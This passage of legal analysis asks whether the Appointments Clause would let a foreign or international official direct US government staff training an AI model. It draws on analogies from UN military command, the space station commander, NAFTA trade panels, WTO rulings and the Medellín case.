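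One trial-level judge has held that foreign officers directing American troops do not need appointments, but his ruling does not bind other courts, and part of his reasoning is open to doubt. He had good support for relying on the mission's temporary nature, which fits the Supreme Court's old cases about the surgeon and the merchant. But he also treated the President's control over the UN officers as a sign that they were not officers under the Clause, whereas under *Edmond* supervision only makes an officer inferior.

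The Norwegian director could not rely on the stronger half of his argument, because her post is permanent. A civilian engineer who refused her order would also have a better chance than New of getting a ruling. If the engineer were suspended and challenged the suspension, the government could hardly claim that a lawsuit about a data center would undermine discipline among troops in the field.

### Civil servants on loan

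Federal agencies can lend civilians to international organizations too. Under Title 5 of the US Code, the head of an agency may detail an employee to one for up to five years, and the President may allow three more. The organization assigns the daily work, but the employee keeps her federal job, pay and benefits. Section 628 of the Foreign Assistance Act also allows the loan of any federal officer or employee if the President thinks it would serve US foreign policy. According to the Congressional Research Service, the person may join the organization's staff or give it technical or scientific help.

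Title 5 also allows transfers. An employee who transfers with her agency's consent leaves the federal payroll and works for the organization, usually with a right to her old job or a similar one if she returns within five years.

A detail and a transfer differ in who can discipline the employee. On a detail, her agency remains her employer and can discipline her or call her back. The organization can send her home if it is unhappy with her work. She has to follow its instructions because her agency has assigned her to. After a transfer, the organization is her employer and can punish or dismiss her under its own staff rules. The US government may no longer be able to tell her what to do. The UN Charter, for example, forbids the UN's staff to take instructions from any government.

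Neither arrangement poses an obvious problem under the Appointments Clause, because the employee does the organization's work. If the United States lent a statistician to the World Health Organization in Geneva, her foreign supervisor would not be running an American program. The United States could likewise lend AI engineers to the Norwegian director's organization to help design safety tests.

At the data center, by contrast, the engineers stay where they are and the foreign official comes to direct them. The agency could try to avoid the difficulty by formally detailing the whole staff to the international body while they kept training the government's model on the government's computers. But the official would still be in charge of a federal project, and a court that looked past the paperwork would have to ask the same questions about her authority as if the staff had never been detailed.

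### The space station commander

The International Space Station is a closer civilian parallel. NASA's rules in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Space Flight* require its crew there to comply with the station commander's "orders and directions." A panel of the partner space agencies chooses the commander, who can be a citizen of any partner state. In 2001, the Russian cosmonaut Yury Usachev commanded a crew with two Americans. An astronaut who willfully disobeys a commander's order could face a fine or up to a year in prison under US law.

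The duty to obey therefore comes from an American regulation, which NASA issued under an American statute, even when the commander has no US appointment. The Norwegian director's position would resemble the commander's in this respect. Both posts also continue when the occupant changes, and orders from either can take effect at once.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the commander can withdraw approval for an experiment on a crew member if it would endanger that person or threaten the mission, and his decision is final. A Russian commander could therefore end an American medical experiment on safety grounds without any American official's consent.

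For most other purposes, the commander works under a Flight Director on the ground, who directs the mission. The Flight Director is normally a NASA official in Houston, although the rules do not require an American. The partner agencies settle many decisions in advance in the Flight Rules. The commander can change the crew's routine on his own authority to deal with emergencies and other urgent work. If someone questions how he has used his authority, the matter goes to the Flight Director.

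The partners have a joint disciplinary policy, which can affect whether an astronaut gets future flights, but each agency can also apply its own country's laws and procedures to the people it sends. NASA therefore keeps its usual powers over its own employees. Recall is less useful for astronauts than for soldiers or detailed staff, because bringing an astronaut home early requires a spacecraft.

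The station shows that the United States has been willing to make civilians obey a foreigner who had no Article II appointment, but not that a court would approve. One could defend the arrangement by comparing the commander to a ship's captain, who needs authority over everyone aboard but does not set national policy. That defense would cover an AI director who could stop a particular training run in an emergency, but would not easily cover one who decided which models the government should build.

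### Applying these arrangements to AI staff

An AI agreement could copy much of the military arrangement. The director could assign tasks for a defined program while the agency kept control of hiring, pay and discipline. She could give instructions to an American project head, who would then give orders to the staff. If the project head thought an instruction was unlawful or outside the agreement, she could refer it to her superiors. These arrangements would make the director look less like a federal officer, though the permanence of her post would still suggest that she was one.

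Referring orders upward works less well when the order is to stop. If the project head continued training while she waited for Washington, the answer might come too late to prevent the harm the director feared. The agreement could instead require the staff to pause at once and let a US official decide whether to resume. That would preserve American control of the final decision, but it might not satisfy the 2007 test, because the order to pause would take effect before a US official reviewed it.

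The President's freedom to withdraw helps make foreign command lawful, but other governments would want the director's orders to hold even when the President disagreed with them. If the armed forces ran the project, the argument in the 1996 opinion would let the President choose the director. But under the Office of Legal Counsel's 1995 view of the commander-in-chief power, the agreement could not stop him from replacing her at any time.

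Even for a military project, the commander-in-chief argument might not cover all the staff. The Office of Legal Counsel was writing about "military missions in the field," where a President has to choose commanders and move troops. Using an AI system to guide a joint operation with allies fits that description fairly well, but the work of civilian programmers training a general-purpose model in Virginia does not, even if the Defense Department pays them.

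The argument is even weaker in a civilian agency such as the Department of Energy. Congress creates the agency's offices and can specify by statute which official makes a decision, and the President cannot rely on military command to reassign that decision. He could rely on the 1996 opinion's other argument, about diplomacy, but his power to negotiate the terms of an international project does not by itself give a foreign official authority over employees at a laboratory in the United States. The space station did not depend on the commander-in-chief power, but NASA needed a statute and a regulation to make its astronauts obey the station's commander. A civilian AI project would probably need the same, and under *Freytag* even a statute could not excuse a breach of the Clause.

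## Binational trade panels under NAFTA Chapter 19 and its successor

Since 1989, a federal statute has required two civilian agencies to follow the decisions of panels whose members the United States and a foreign government choose jointly. The panels replace federal courts in reviewing US duties on imports from Canada and, since 1994, Mexico. They are closer to a civilian AI project than Foch's command was, because the agencies obey them under an act of Congress, not the President's military powers. Four lawsuits challenged the panels between 1992 and 2006, but none settled whether the panelists had to be appointed under the Clause.

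### A compromise with Canada

The panels deal with two kinds of import duty. An anti-dumping duty applies when a foreign company sells goods in the United States for less than their fair value, and a countervailing duty offsets a subsidy from a foreign government. If a Canadian mill charged $10 for a board at home and $8 in the United States, the anti-dumping duty might be $2. The Department of Commerce decides whether there has been dumping or a subsidy. The International Trade Commission (ITC), another federal agency, decides whether the imports harm or threaten to harm an American industry. A duty applies only if both agencies find against the imports.

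Ordinarily, a company that disagrees can appeal to the Court of International Trade and then to a federal appeals court. Canada distrusted the American system when it negotiated a free trade agreement with the United States in the 1980s. According to Applegate's *Chapter 19 of the NAFTA* (1997), Canada believed that domestic politics influenced the American agencies. It wanted the United States either to change its laws substantially or to share common laws and a common tribunal with Canada. The United States refused both, and the two governments compromised. Each kept its own laws but let a binational panel decide whether its agencies had followed them. Americans also gained, because some Canadian decisions on dumping and subsidies had previously escaped review in Canada's courts, as the Department of Justice noted in its *Brief for Respondents* (2006), which defended the panels in the last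 of the four lawsuits.

The United States and Canada planned to use the panels for at most seven years while they wrote joint rules on subsidies and unfair pricing, but they never agreed on the rules. In 1994, Chapter 19 of the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) made the panels permanent and extended them to Mexico (Congressional Research Service, *NAFTA Binational Panel System*, 1998).

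The Trump administration's negotiators were unhappy with the panels when they renegotiated NAFTA, but Canada insisted on keeping them. Baker and Keiser (2019), in *NAFTA/USMCA Dispute Settlement Mechanisms and the Constitution*, report that Chapter 10 of the United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA) repeats NAFTA's Chapter 19 almost word for word, with some additions about digital filing. They thought Congress had never properly examined whether the panels were constitutional, and urged it to do so before approving the USMCA.

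The panels were busiest in their early years. By October 1993 governments had set up 48 panels and appeal committees, 30 of them to review American decisions. In 2017 the Canadian Bar Association's *Disputing the dispute settlement mechanism* counted only three Canadian requests in the previous ten years.

### How a panel overrides an agency

The NAFTA countries agreed to keep a roster of at least 75 candidates, including as many judges and former judges as practicable. For each dispute, the two governments involved pick two panelists each, and each may strike up to four of the other's candidates. The governments then agree on a fifth panelist or draw lots to decide which of them chooses. Most of the panelists must be lawyers, and no panelist may take instructions from any government. The Office of the US Trade Representative picks the American panelists, so they are not nominated by the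 President or confirmed by the Senate.

Either government can ask for a panel, although American law lets the US government do so only if a private party has requested it. Once either government asks, the courts can no longer review the agency's decision. The panel applies the importing country's law and is supposed to defer to the agency as much as that country's courts would. A panel reviewing an American duty therefore applies American statutes and precedents, even if three of its five members are Canadian.

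The panel can uphold the agency's decision or send it back for action "not inconsistent with" the panel's decision, but it cannot set a duty itself. The same panel then reviews the agency's new decision and can send that back too. Federal law requires Commerce and the ITC to comply, and bars the courts from reviewing what they do in response. The panel's final decision should come within 315 days of the request.

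A government that loses can ask for an extraordinary challenge committee, but a private company cannot. The committee has three members, all judges or former judges. Each government picks one, and the two governments draw lots to decide which of them picks the third. To win, a government must show serious misconduct by a panelist, a serious departure from a fundamental rule of procedure, or a clear excess of the panel's powers. It must also show that this affected the decision and threatens the integrity of the panel system. An ordinary legal mistake is not enough, so the committee's review is much narrower than an appeal.

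A dispute over Canadian lumber shows how much power this can give a panel. In 2001 American producers asked for duties on Canadian softwood, and the ITC found that the imports threatened their industry. Canada requested a panel to review that finding. The panel of three Americans and two Canadians sent issues back to the ITC several times. The ITC eventually decided that the evidence did not support a finding of threat, and the panel approved that decision in October 2004.

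The US government thought that the panel had made several errors, and asked for a challenge committee. It also argued that one of the American panelists, a private lawyer with another case before the ITC, might appear biased. The committee, with one American and two Canadians, unanimously rejected these arguments in August 2005. A federal agency had reversed its own finding after a panel told it to reconsider, and the government had no further appeal. The panel's decisions were also unanimous, so the Canadians had not outvoted the Americans. But none of the panelists, American or Canadian, had been appointed as officers under Article II.

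### Are the panelists officers?

Critics based their objection on the "significant authority" test from *Buckley*. The panelists decide whether an American agency has imposed a duty lawfully, and the agency must act on their decision. If that authority makes them officers, the Canadian panelists have no valid appointment. According to the Congressional Research Service, critics argued that the American panelists also had no valid appointment, because they were principal officers whom the Senate had not confirmed.

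*Edmond* and *Arthrex* have since strengthened the point about principal officers. No Senate-confirmed official can reverse a panel, and the ITC in the lumber case was in much the same position as the Patent Office director. However, the main dispute about the panels is whether their members hold federal offices, which nobody doubted in the case of the patent judges.

Law professors debated whether the panels were constitutional in the *Washington and Lee Law Review* in 1992. In *Appointments with disaster*, an online summary of his article for the review, Chen (2012) argues that the panels violate both the Appointments Clause and Article III of the Constitution, which vests federal judicial power in the courts. He also denies that they fit any exception allowing the government to delegate power to people who are not officers. The review's Volume 49, Issue 4 included an article by Alan Morrison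 on the panels' "Appointments Clause Problems," one by William Davey that called the supposed conflict "false," and one by Harold Bruff titled "Can Buckley Clear Customs?" The Congressional Research Service lists Davey and Bruff among those who thought the panels constitutional.

Most of the constitutional scholars who studied the original proposal agreed with Davey and Bruff. One of their arguments was that panelists apply American law only because an international agreement has adopted it, so their authority does not come from US law in *Buckley*'s sense. NAFTA's text gave this some support, since it made the countries' duty statutes part of the agreement "solely for purposes of the panel review." But this explains only where a panel finds its rules. The ITC had to act on the panel's decision because an American statute required it to, and without that statute the panel could not have changed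 American law.

The Department of Justice relied more on history. Its lawyers cited a long series of mixed commissions, from those set up under the Jay Treaty to the tribunal that settled American claims against Iran after the hostage crisis of 1979–81. They noted that international tribunals had decided private claims on at least 249 occasions between the Jay Treaty and the Second World War, many of them involving the United States. No court had held any of the American agreements to use such tribunals unconstitutional.

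The lumber producers replied that none of the earlier agreements had required Americans to bring claims under American law before a mixed or foreign tribunal. The department answered with a 1935 agreement that let a tribunal apply American law to damage from a Canadian smelter. This answers the producers' point about American law, but the smelter tribunal was still quite different from a trade panel, because it judged harm from a Canadian factory and did not tell an American agency to reconsider its work. Many of the other commissions decided how much compensation one country owed for injuries to the other's citizens. Of the 565 awards by one Jay Treaty commission, 553 went to Americans.

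In its own brief, the department also called the tariff cases "regulatory disputes." That description is fair, but it also means the cases are less like claims for compensation. The history is good evidence that the United States can let a mixed body make a binding decision, but weaker evidence that such a body can supervise how a federal agency applies a regulatory statute.

The department's best argument was that the panelists' work is temporary. The American candidates spend a year on a list, but they have no duties unless the government puts them on a panel, and they are paid only for their time on it. They can do other work while they serve, and their authority ends with the case. This makes them much like the merchant in *Auffmordt*.

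A critic could reply that the panel system is permanent even though the panelists are not. Chief Justice John Marshall wrote in 1823 that a position is hard to distinguish from an office if its duties continue when the person changes, and every new panel does much the same work as the last. But the merchant's role in *Auffmordt* was also permanent, since customs law provided for a merchant whenever an importer demanded a new valuation. The Supreme Court still looked at whether each merchant's work continued beyond the case. Unless a court narrowed *Auffmordt*, it would probably have to treat panelists the same way.

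A year before the Justice Department's 2007 opinion, the brief used almost the same definition of an office. It added that the panelists were not federal employees, which would have been enough to put them outside the Appointments Clause under the 1995 opinion. The panels therefore have a good defense under either test, unlike the Norwegian director.

Two later objections complicate the defense without defeating it. In *Free Enterprise Fund* (2010), the Supreme Court considered a board that regulates accountants. The President could remove the commissioners who oversaw the board only for good cause, and they could remove its members only for good cause. The Court held that these two layers of protection left the President with too little control. *The North American Free Trade Agreement* (Garman and Bell 2011) argues that the same reasoning could apply to the panels. A trade group for American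 lumber producers also thought the ruling reinforced doubts about them.

The President has little control over panelists. Under NAFTA's rules, a government that thought a panelist had broken the code of conduct could remove that person only if the other government agreed. The President therefore could not dismiss even an American panelist on his own. But *Free Enterprise Fund* was about the removal of federal officers, so it adds to the case against the panels only if a court first decides that the panelists are officers.

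The other objection concerns the form of the agreement. Baker and Keiser point out that both houses of Congress put NAFTA into effect by ordinary legislation, rather than two-thirds of the Senate approving it as a treaty. They think this complicates the constitutional analysis. For example, it makes Attorney General Griggs's argument about the treaty-making power harder to use. An AI agreement in the same form would have the same weakness. The argument from temporary work would be unaffected, because it depends on what panelists do, not on how the agreement became law.

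### Whether the decisions are only advice

The dispute about officers would hardly matter if the panels only gave advice. That description has some support, because a panel sends the case back to an American agency for a new decision and does not itself collect or cancel a duty. On this view, the panels resemble the Preventive Services Task Force before 2010.

The statute makes this view hard to maintain. Commerce and the ITC must take action "not inconsistent with" a panel's decision, and they have no right to reject it because they disagree. The phrase leaves them some room, since an agency whose reasoning is faulted may be able to reach the same result for better reasons. But the same panel judges whether the new reasons are good enough, and it can keep sending the case back.

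Congress also distinguished binding decisions from advice. It wrote a second procedure, for use only if a court struck down the first, that let the President choose whether to accept a panel's decision. It would not have needed this procedure if the agencies had been free from the start to choose whether to accept panel decisions. The Department of Justice drew the same distinction in 2006, when it called decisions under the first procedure "binding" and "conclusive" and said that they would become recommendations only under the second.

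After the USMCA replaced NAFTA, speakers in the Federalist Society's *Is There a Constitutional Issue in the USMCA?* were still debating whether the panels bind the United States under domestic law. The NAFTA statute fairly clearly required the agencies to comply, although Congress could always change the law. A panel's decision needed an American official to carry it out, but that official was closer to the Patent Office director in *Arthrex* than to someone considering advice.

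### The President's power to accept a decision

Section 1516a(g) of Title 19 of the US Code contains both the second procedure and the agencies' duty to comply. If a court held that duty unconstitutional, the President could "accept, as a whole," any panel or committee decision that sent a case back to an agency. The agency would then have to follow the decision, and no court could review the President's or the agency's actions.

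If a court had struck down the panels shortly before the lumber panel sent its case back to the ITC, the ITC could have ignored the panel's decision unless the President accepted it. He would have had to accept or refuse the decision as a whole. Because the choice was his, the panel could no longer have bound the government.

The lumber producers objected that this let the President disregard a court's ruling. The department replied that the ruling would only have stopped Congress from making panel decisions binding, and would have left the President free to agree with one. The producers also argued that Congress could not limit him to accepting or rejecting a decision in full. The department responded by citing a 1994 Supreme Court case about military bases, in which a law gave the President the same kind of choice about a commission's recommendations. It warned that the producers' arguments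 could also endanger a statute that lets the President carry out certain decisions of the UN Security Council.

These are strong replies if the President considers each decision. But Ronald Reagan accepted all future panel and committee decisions in an order published in January 1989, in case the second procedure took effect. Bill Clinton did the same for NAFTA in 1993. If a court had struck down the panels, these orders would have kept the agencies following the panels' decisions.

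The producers argued that the orders went beyond what the statute allowed. The text gives them some support, because it allows the President to accept "the decision" within the period the panel sets, which suggests that Congress expected him to consider each decision separately. The department saw nothing in the statute or the Constitution that prevented him from accepting all decisions in advance. It also argued that the court had no power to consider the question before the orders took effect.

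A President who accepts a decision before it is written is not really taking advice, whereas the chief judge in *Freytag* at least had an opinion to read. But a President can revoke an executive order, so if he disliked a particular result, he could withdraw his acceptance in time to stop it. The ITC could not withdraw from its statutory duty. It is hard to say which of these points would persuade a court. A President who reviewed each decision and then signed it would have a much stronger legal position.

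### Four lawsuits without an answer

In 1988, some people thought due process required at least a chance to challenge the panel system itself, so Congress allowed one kind of challenge. Someone who had taken part in a panel case could bring a constitutional challenge directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., within 30 days of the end of the panel's review. The Supreme Court would hear any appeal. No other court could consider whether the panel system was constitutional.

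The first suit, filed in 1992, failed because it did not follow this route. The plaintiffs had not taken part in a panel case, and they sued in an ordinary federal trial court because they also wanted to challenge the rule that required them to take part in one first. The court dismissed the case in May 1993, ruling in effect that they had sued in the wrong court.

The Coalition for Fair Lumber Imports, which represented American producers, brought a more promising case in September 1994. It had taken part in a panel review of a countervailing duty on Canadian lumber. The panel had twice sent the subsidy finding back to Commerce, and a challenge committee had upheld the panel. But the United States and Canada opened lumber talks, and the coalition withdrew its suit on January 5, 1995. Gesser (1998), in *Why NAFTA Violates the Canadian Constitution*, attributes the withdrawal to a settlement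 of the lumber dispute.

The American Coalition for Competitive Trade, a nonprofit association of companies and other organizations, filed the third suit in January 1997. It admitted that it had not taken part in a panel case, but argued that it could sue anyway and that Congress could not constitutionally allow only participants to bring challenges.

In November 1997, the appeals court dismissed *American Coalition for Competitive Trade v. Clinton* in an opinion by Judge Wald. To have standing, the right to bring a case in federal court, plaintiffs must show that what they object to has caused them a real injury. The association said that its members had lost jobs because of NAFTA, but it had not identified a member whom a panel had harmed. The court also upheld the statute's limit on who could sue. It thought that Congress could require people to go through a panel case first, although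 a complete ban on constitutional challenges would raise serious due process concerns. The association could try again if it found someone who had suffered an injury.

The lumber producers believed they had been harmed when the ITC reversed its finding of a threat. Their coalition returned to the appeals court in September 2005, arguing that the panels violated the Appointments Clause, due process and Article III. The Justice Department responded to all of these arguments in March 2006. The court dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction on December 12, 2006, according to Harvard Law School's *D.C. Circuit Dismisses Challenge to NAFTA*, although a ruling on the Clause had seemed likely. Garman and Bell say settlements kept both lumber suits from reaching a decision on the constitutional question.

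They also explain why a company might prefer to settle. If the company lost, it could have to pay the other side's legal costs, unless the court found its position reasonable enough to excuse it. If it won, the President's advance acceptance could still give the panel's decision full effect. The company would then have paid for a ruling that helped others in later cases but left its own duty unchanged.

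Courts dismissed three of the four suits without deciding whether the panels were lawful, and the plaintiffs withdrew the other. The suits' failure is therefore weak evidence that the panels are lawful. It does suggest that an arrangement can last for decades while its constitutionality remains in doubt, especially if Congress controls who may challenge it.

### A panel for AI decisions

An AI agreement could copy the panels instead of creating a director with standing powers. Congress could bar an agency by law from releasing a model's weights until it found that the model met certain safety limits. If another member state disputed the finding, it could ask for a panel with members from both countries. The panel would examine the agency's evidence, apply the American statute, and either uphold the finding or send it back to the agency, and would then dissolve.

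The panelists would have a good argument that they did not hold offices, because each would serve in only one case. They would also be further from the daily work than the Norwegian director, because the engineers would still take orders from the agency and only the agency would have to respond to the panel.

This procedure would be harder to use for an order to stop a training run. The trade panels had a large body of statutes and precedents to apply, while Congress would have to write a standard for deciding when training had become too dangerous. If Congress told the panel to do whatever was safest, the panelists would be making policy, and the comparison with a merchant who values cloth would be less convincing.

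The panels are also slow. An importer can get its money back if a panel finds, after 315 days, that a duty was unlawful. The delay would matter much more for a release of model weights, which nobody could undo. Congress could require the agency to wait until the panel had finished. An American statute, not an order by the panel, would then impose the wait, but a foreign government could still start it by making a request, which would give that government something close to a temporary veto.

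The safest version would make the panel's decision a recommendation and let the President or a cabinet secretary decide whether to accept it. Other governments might object that this gives them too little protection against an American official who wants to go ahead. They could ask the President to accept all the panel's decisions in advance, as Reagan and Clinton did for the trade panels, but he or his successor could withdraw that acceptance just when it mattered.

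Under the reasoning in the 1997 case, someone whose only objection was a dislike of foreign influence over American AI would probably not have standing to challenge a panel's authority. A company might have standing if it had a contract to use the model and lost money when a panel blocked the release. Congress could require the company to go through the panel's proceedings first and then sue in a single court, but a law that barred every court from hearing the company's constitutional claim would be much more vulnerable.

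## WTO rulings that take effect only through US officials

The Department of Commerce and the ITC must follow a binational panel's decision, but they can ignore a World Trade Organization (WTO) ruling until a US official tells them to act on it. Congress set this rule in the Uruguay Round Agreements Act of 1994, which approved US membership of the WTO. This rule largely avoids the Appointments Clause objection, because a ruling has no effect in American law until a US official decides to act on it. A critic can still argue that other governments put so much pressure on that official that the decision is a formality.

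### How the WTO decides a dispute

If the European Union (EU) thinks an American duty on Spanish olives breaks WTO rules, it must first ask the United States for talks, and it can usually request a panel after 60 days. The Clinton administration explained this procedure to Congress in the International Trade Administration's *WTO Statement of Administrative Action (Dispute Settlement Understanding)*, which accompanied the 1994 bill. A panel normally has three members, from government or private life. None may be a citizen of a country in the dispute unless the governments involved agree, so an American will rarely judge a case against the United States. If the two sides cannot agree on the panelists within 20 days, the WTO's Director-General can choose them.

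Either side can appeal on points of law to the Appellate Body, which is supposed to have seven members, three of whom hear each case. The WTO's member governments choose the members by consensus for four-year terms. Panelists serve for a single dispute, like the trade panelists under NAFTA, but a seat on the Appellate Body is a permanent post, so the comparison with the merchant in *Auffmordt* would not help its members. A defense of their role has to rely on how little effect their rulings have in American law.

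Member governments adopt a panel's report unless one side appeals or every government agrees to reject it, so the United States cannot block a report against it by voting no. The report recommends that the losing country bring its measure into line with the rules, normally within 15 months. If the country misses its deadline, it must, on request, negotiate compensation such as lower tariffs on other goods. If those talks fail, the winning country can get permission to withdraw trade benefits worth as much as it has lost.

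The Clinton administration told Congress that a losing country could also do nothing and accept retaliation. That was a fair description of the practical choices, but it understated the international obligation. Under WTO rules, compensation and retaliation are temporary, and full compliance is preferred.

### An Appellate Body without members

All seven seats on the Appellate Body were vacant in February 2026 (Kanth, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*, 2026). On November 24, Colombia asked on behalf of 132 WTO members to start filling them, and the United States refused to support the request. It was the group's 102nd attempt (WTO, *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States*, 2026). The United States says the Appellate Body created obligations that WTO members had never accepted, and has listed 56 examples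 from 2000 to 2019.

The vacancies give a losing government a way to block a ruling. If it appeals, the members cannot adopt the panel's report until the appeal is over, which may never happen because there is no one to hear it. The United States appealed in February 2026 after losing a case about tax credits in the Inflation Reduction Act. Some governments have agreed to use arbitrators for appeals among themselves. But the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) argued in *EU Statements as delivered at the DSB meeting, 24 July 2026* (2026) that the WTO had not guaranteed a binding two-stage process since December 2019.

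### What the 1994 Act leaves to American officials

Under Section 102 of the Act, a WTO rule has no effect if it conflicts with a US law. The section also allows only the federal government to sue under the WTO agreements or challenge an agency's action for breaching them. A Spanish olive company therefore cannot sue in a US court to enforce a WTO ruling that the EU won.

Sections 123 and 129 give American officials a way to comply with WTO rulings if they want to. Section 123 applies when a ruling goes against an agency's regulation or general practice. According to the U.S. Code, before the agency can change it in response, the US Trade Representative, a Senate-confirmed official who handles trade policy for the President, must consult committees of Congress and seek advice from the private sector. The agency must also publish its proposal and take public comments. The change must normally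 wait another 60 days, during which two committees may vote on it, but their votes do not bind the agency. These steps do not apply to the ITC.

Section 129 covers decisions about particular imports. Under the U.S. Code's *Administrative action following WTO panel reports*, the Trade Representative can ask Commerce for a new decision that is "not inconsistent with" the WTO's findings. Commerce must issue one within 180 days. The Trade Representative can then direct Commerce to put all or part of it into effect, but does not have to.

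The ITC has more say. The Trade Representative first asks the ITC whether existing law allows it to comply with the ruling. The Trade Representative can require a new decision, due within 120 days, only if most commissioners say yes.

NAFTA's implementing statute used the same phrase, "not inconsistent with," for the agencies' duty to follow binational panels. But a binational panel's decision created that duty by itself, while a WTO ruling requires nothing from Commerce until the Trade Representative makes a request. Complying with a WTO ruling also affects only later imports, whereas a company that wins before a binational panel may get back duties it has already paid.

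Congress later gave the Trade Representative another option, a fund for settling WTO disputes. The government can therefore end some disputes by paying the other side, without changing the measure that the WTO criticized.

### Spanish olives

In August 2018, the United States imposed combined anti-subsidy and anti-dumping duties of 30 to 44 percent on ripe olives from Spain, according to Agroportal, a Portuguese farming website. The EU challenged them, and in November 2021 a WTO panel found that the anti-subsidy duties broke WTO rules.

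The Department of Commerce reopened the matter in July 2022, saying in its *Notice of Commencement of a Compliance Proceeding Pursuant to Section 129* (2022) that it would gather information and consider what it needed to change. It made a new decision on December 20 and announced in January that it was putting the decision into effect (Department of Commerce, *Ripe Olives From Spain*, 2023). Among other things, Commerce revised one company's subsidy rate and reconsidered whether the subsidies were specific enough to count under the rules (antidumping.vn, *Dispute Settlement DS577*). The United States told the WTO that it had complied.

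The EU disagreed because Commerce's new decision again applied section 771B of the US Tariff Act, even though the original panel had objected to the statute itself. Some of the subsidies had gone to olive growers, not to the companies that processed and exported the olives. Section 771B lets Commerce treat such a subsidy, in some circumstances, as a benefit to the processor. The USTR's *U.S. Integrated Executive Summary* (2023) defended Commerce by pointing out that it had gathered information, analyzed the evidence and reexamined section 771B.

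In February 2024 a second panel ruled for the EU, finding that the United States had still not complied and that section 771B remained inconsistent with WTO rules, according to Olive Oil Times' *World Trade Organization Finds U.S. Noncompliant in Table Olive Trade Spat*. In October 2025 an arbitrator valued the EU's loss at $13.64 million, according to MLex's *WTO arbitrator rules against US Commerce in ripe olives case* (2025). WTO members later authorized the EU to retaliate.

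Neither panel could cancel the duties or repeal the statute. The Trade Representative could order a new decision only within the limits of American law, so full compliance would have required Congress to amend section 771B. Retaliation gave Congress a reason to amend the statute but did not oblige it to.

### Steel and the limits of an adverse ruling

Companies have nevertheless tried to use WTO rulings in American courts. Corus, a Dutch steelmaker, objected to a method called "zeroing" that Commerce used to calculate anti-dumping duties. Suppose steel costs $500 a ton in the Netherlands, and Corus sells one ton in the United States for $450 and another for $550. The average American price is also $500, so on average there is no dumping. With zeroing, Commerce counts the $50 shortfall on the cheaper ton but treats the $50 surplus on the other as zero. It then divides $50 by total sales of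 $1,000 and finds a dumping margin of 5 percent.

Commerce had found a margin of 2.59 percent for Corus, which said the figure would have been minus 4.7 percent without zeroing. By the time the company's appeal reached the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears trade cases, the WTO's Appellate Body had found in a case about Canadian lumber that the United States broke WTO rules by zeroing. Corus relied on an old principle that courts should, where possible, interpret American statutes to fit the country's international obligations.

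The Federal Circuit rejected this argument in *Corus Staal BV v. Department of Commerce* (2005). Judge Mayer wrote that Congress had left the Trade Representative to decide whether and how far to carry out WTO reports. The court would not overturn zeroing on the basis of a WTO ruling "unless and until" the government had adopted the ruling through the statutory procedure. The Congressional Research Service's *World Trade Organization (WTO) Decisions and Their Effect in U.S. Law* notes that courts have found WTO decisions persuasive but have held that they do not bind the United States.

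Two years after Corus lost, the government adopted part of what the company wanted. After a separate case that the European Communities brought, Commerce decided to stop using zeroing in new investigations that relied on its most common way of comparing prices. It postponed the change until February 2007 after members of Congress raised concerns (Congressional Research Service, 2007). But Commerce kept using zeroing in its periodic reviews of existing duties, and the Federal Circuit allowed this difference in *Union Steel* (2013).

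Commerce could change its method without new legislation because the statute allowed either approach. The Federal Circuit had approved zeroing in 2005 and held in 2010 that US law did not require it (*Does U.S. Law Require Zeroing?* (2010)). In the olives case, however, the WTO panel objected to the statute itself, so a new decision by Commerce could not fully settle the dispute.

### The ozone treaty and a World Court judgment

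The 1994 Act explicitly prevents WTO rules from overriding American law. Other agreements and statutes are less clear about the legal effect of an international body's decisions, and courts have had to determine it.

The Montreal Protocol, a treaty to protect the ozone layer, banned the pesticide methyl bromide in developed countries after 2004, except for amounts that its member countries agreed were needed for "critical uses." The members allowed the United States 8,942 metric tons for 2005, of which 7,659 tons could come from new production or imports and the rest had to come from existing stocks. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted these totals. The Natural Resources Defense Council sued, arguing that the EPA had ignored conditions in the members' decisions, including a requirement to take fuller account of existing stocks.

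The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled for the EPA in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006). Judge Randolph held that decisions by the ozone treaty's members were political commitments that no American court could enforce. If the members of a treaty to save fuel later agreed on a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit, he wrote, nobody would think they had changed American law. If the ozone decisions were law, Congress would have either given lawmaking power to an international body or let other countries amend a treaty without the President's signature and the Senate's consent.

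The court read the statute in a way that avoided the question of whether that would be unconstitutional. Judge Edwards agreed with the result but stressed that the holding was narrow and, in his view, did not decide whether an international tribunal's judgment would bind the United States if a treaty promised that it would. A journal note, *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2017), also treats the constitutional doubts as dicta, meaning remarks outside the holding.

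The case is relevant to a foreign veto because the treaty banned methyl bromide unless the members agreed to an exemption. An AI agreement might similarly ban the release of a model's weights unless an international board consented. Randolph's reasoning suggests that an American court might refuse to enforce conditions the board attached to its consent, but it does not settle whether the court would enforce the ban itself if the board withheld consent.

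Congress also told the EPA to phase out methyl bromide no faster than the treaty's schedule as it stood on October 21, 1998. The other countries therefore could not speed up the American phaseout under that provision by later changing the schedule. An AI statute could similarly adopt an international safety standard as it stood on a fixed date. American officials would then apply rules that Congress had been able to read, without receiving new instructions from the body that wrote the standard.

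In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court took up much of the question that Edwards had left open. The International Court of Justice had ruled that the United States failed to tell 51 arrested Mexicans, including José Medellín, that they could ask their consulate for help, and that American courts must reconsider their convictions and sentences. President George W. Bush told state courts to comply, but Texas refused to reopen Medellín's death sentence.

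The Court ruled for Texas by six votes to three. Under the UN Charter, a country "undertakes to comply" with the World Court's judgments. Chief Justice Roberts read this as a promise that the political branches would act later, not as an instruction to American judges. He also concluded that the President could not turn the judgment into binding domestic law on his own. But he accepted that Congress could do so by statute, and that a differently worded treaty might give a tribunal's judgments direct effect. The law professor Curtis Bradley has proposed a general presumption against such direct effect.

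The wording of an AI agreement therefore matters. If the United States only promised to comply with the Norwegian director's decisions, a court following *Medellín* would probably not treat them as law. But *Medellín* was about state courts, and the President has much more power over federal employees. If he ordered the data center's staff to follow the director's decisions, they might have to obey as part of their jobs, even though the decisions had no legal force of their own.

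### When an American decision becomes a formality

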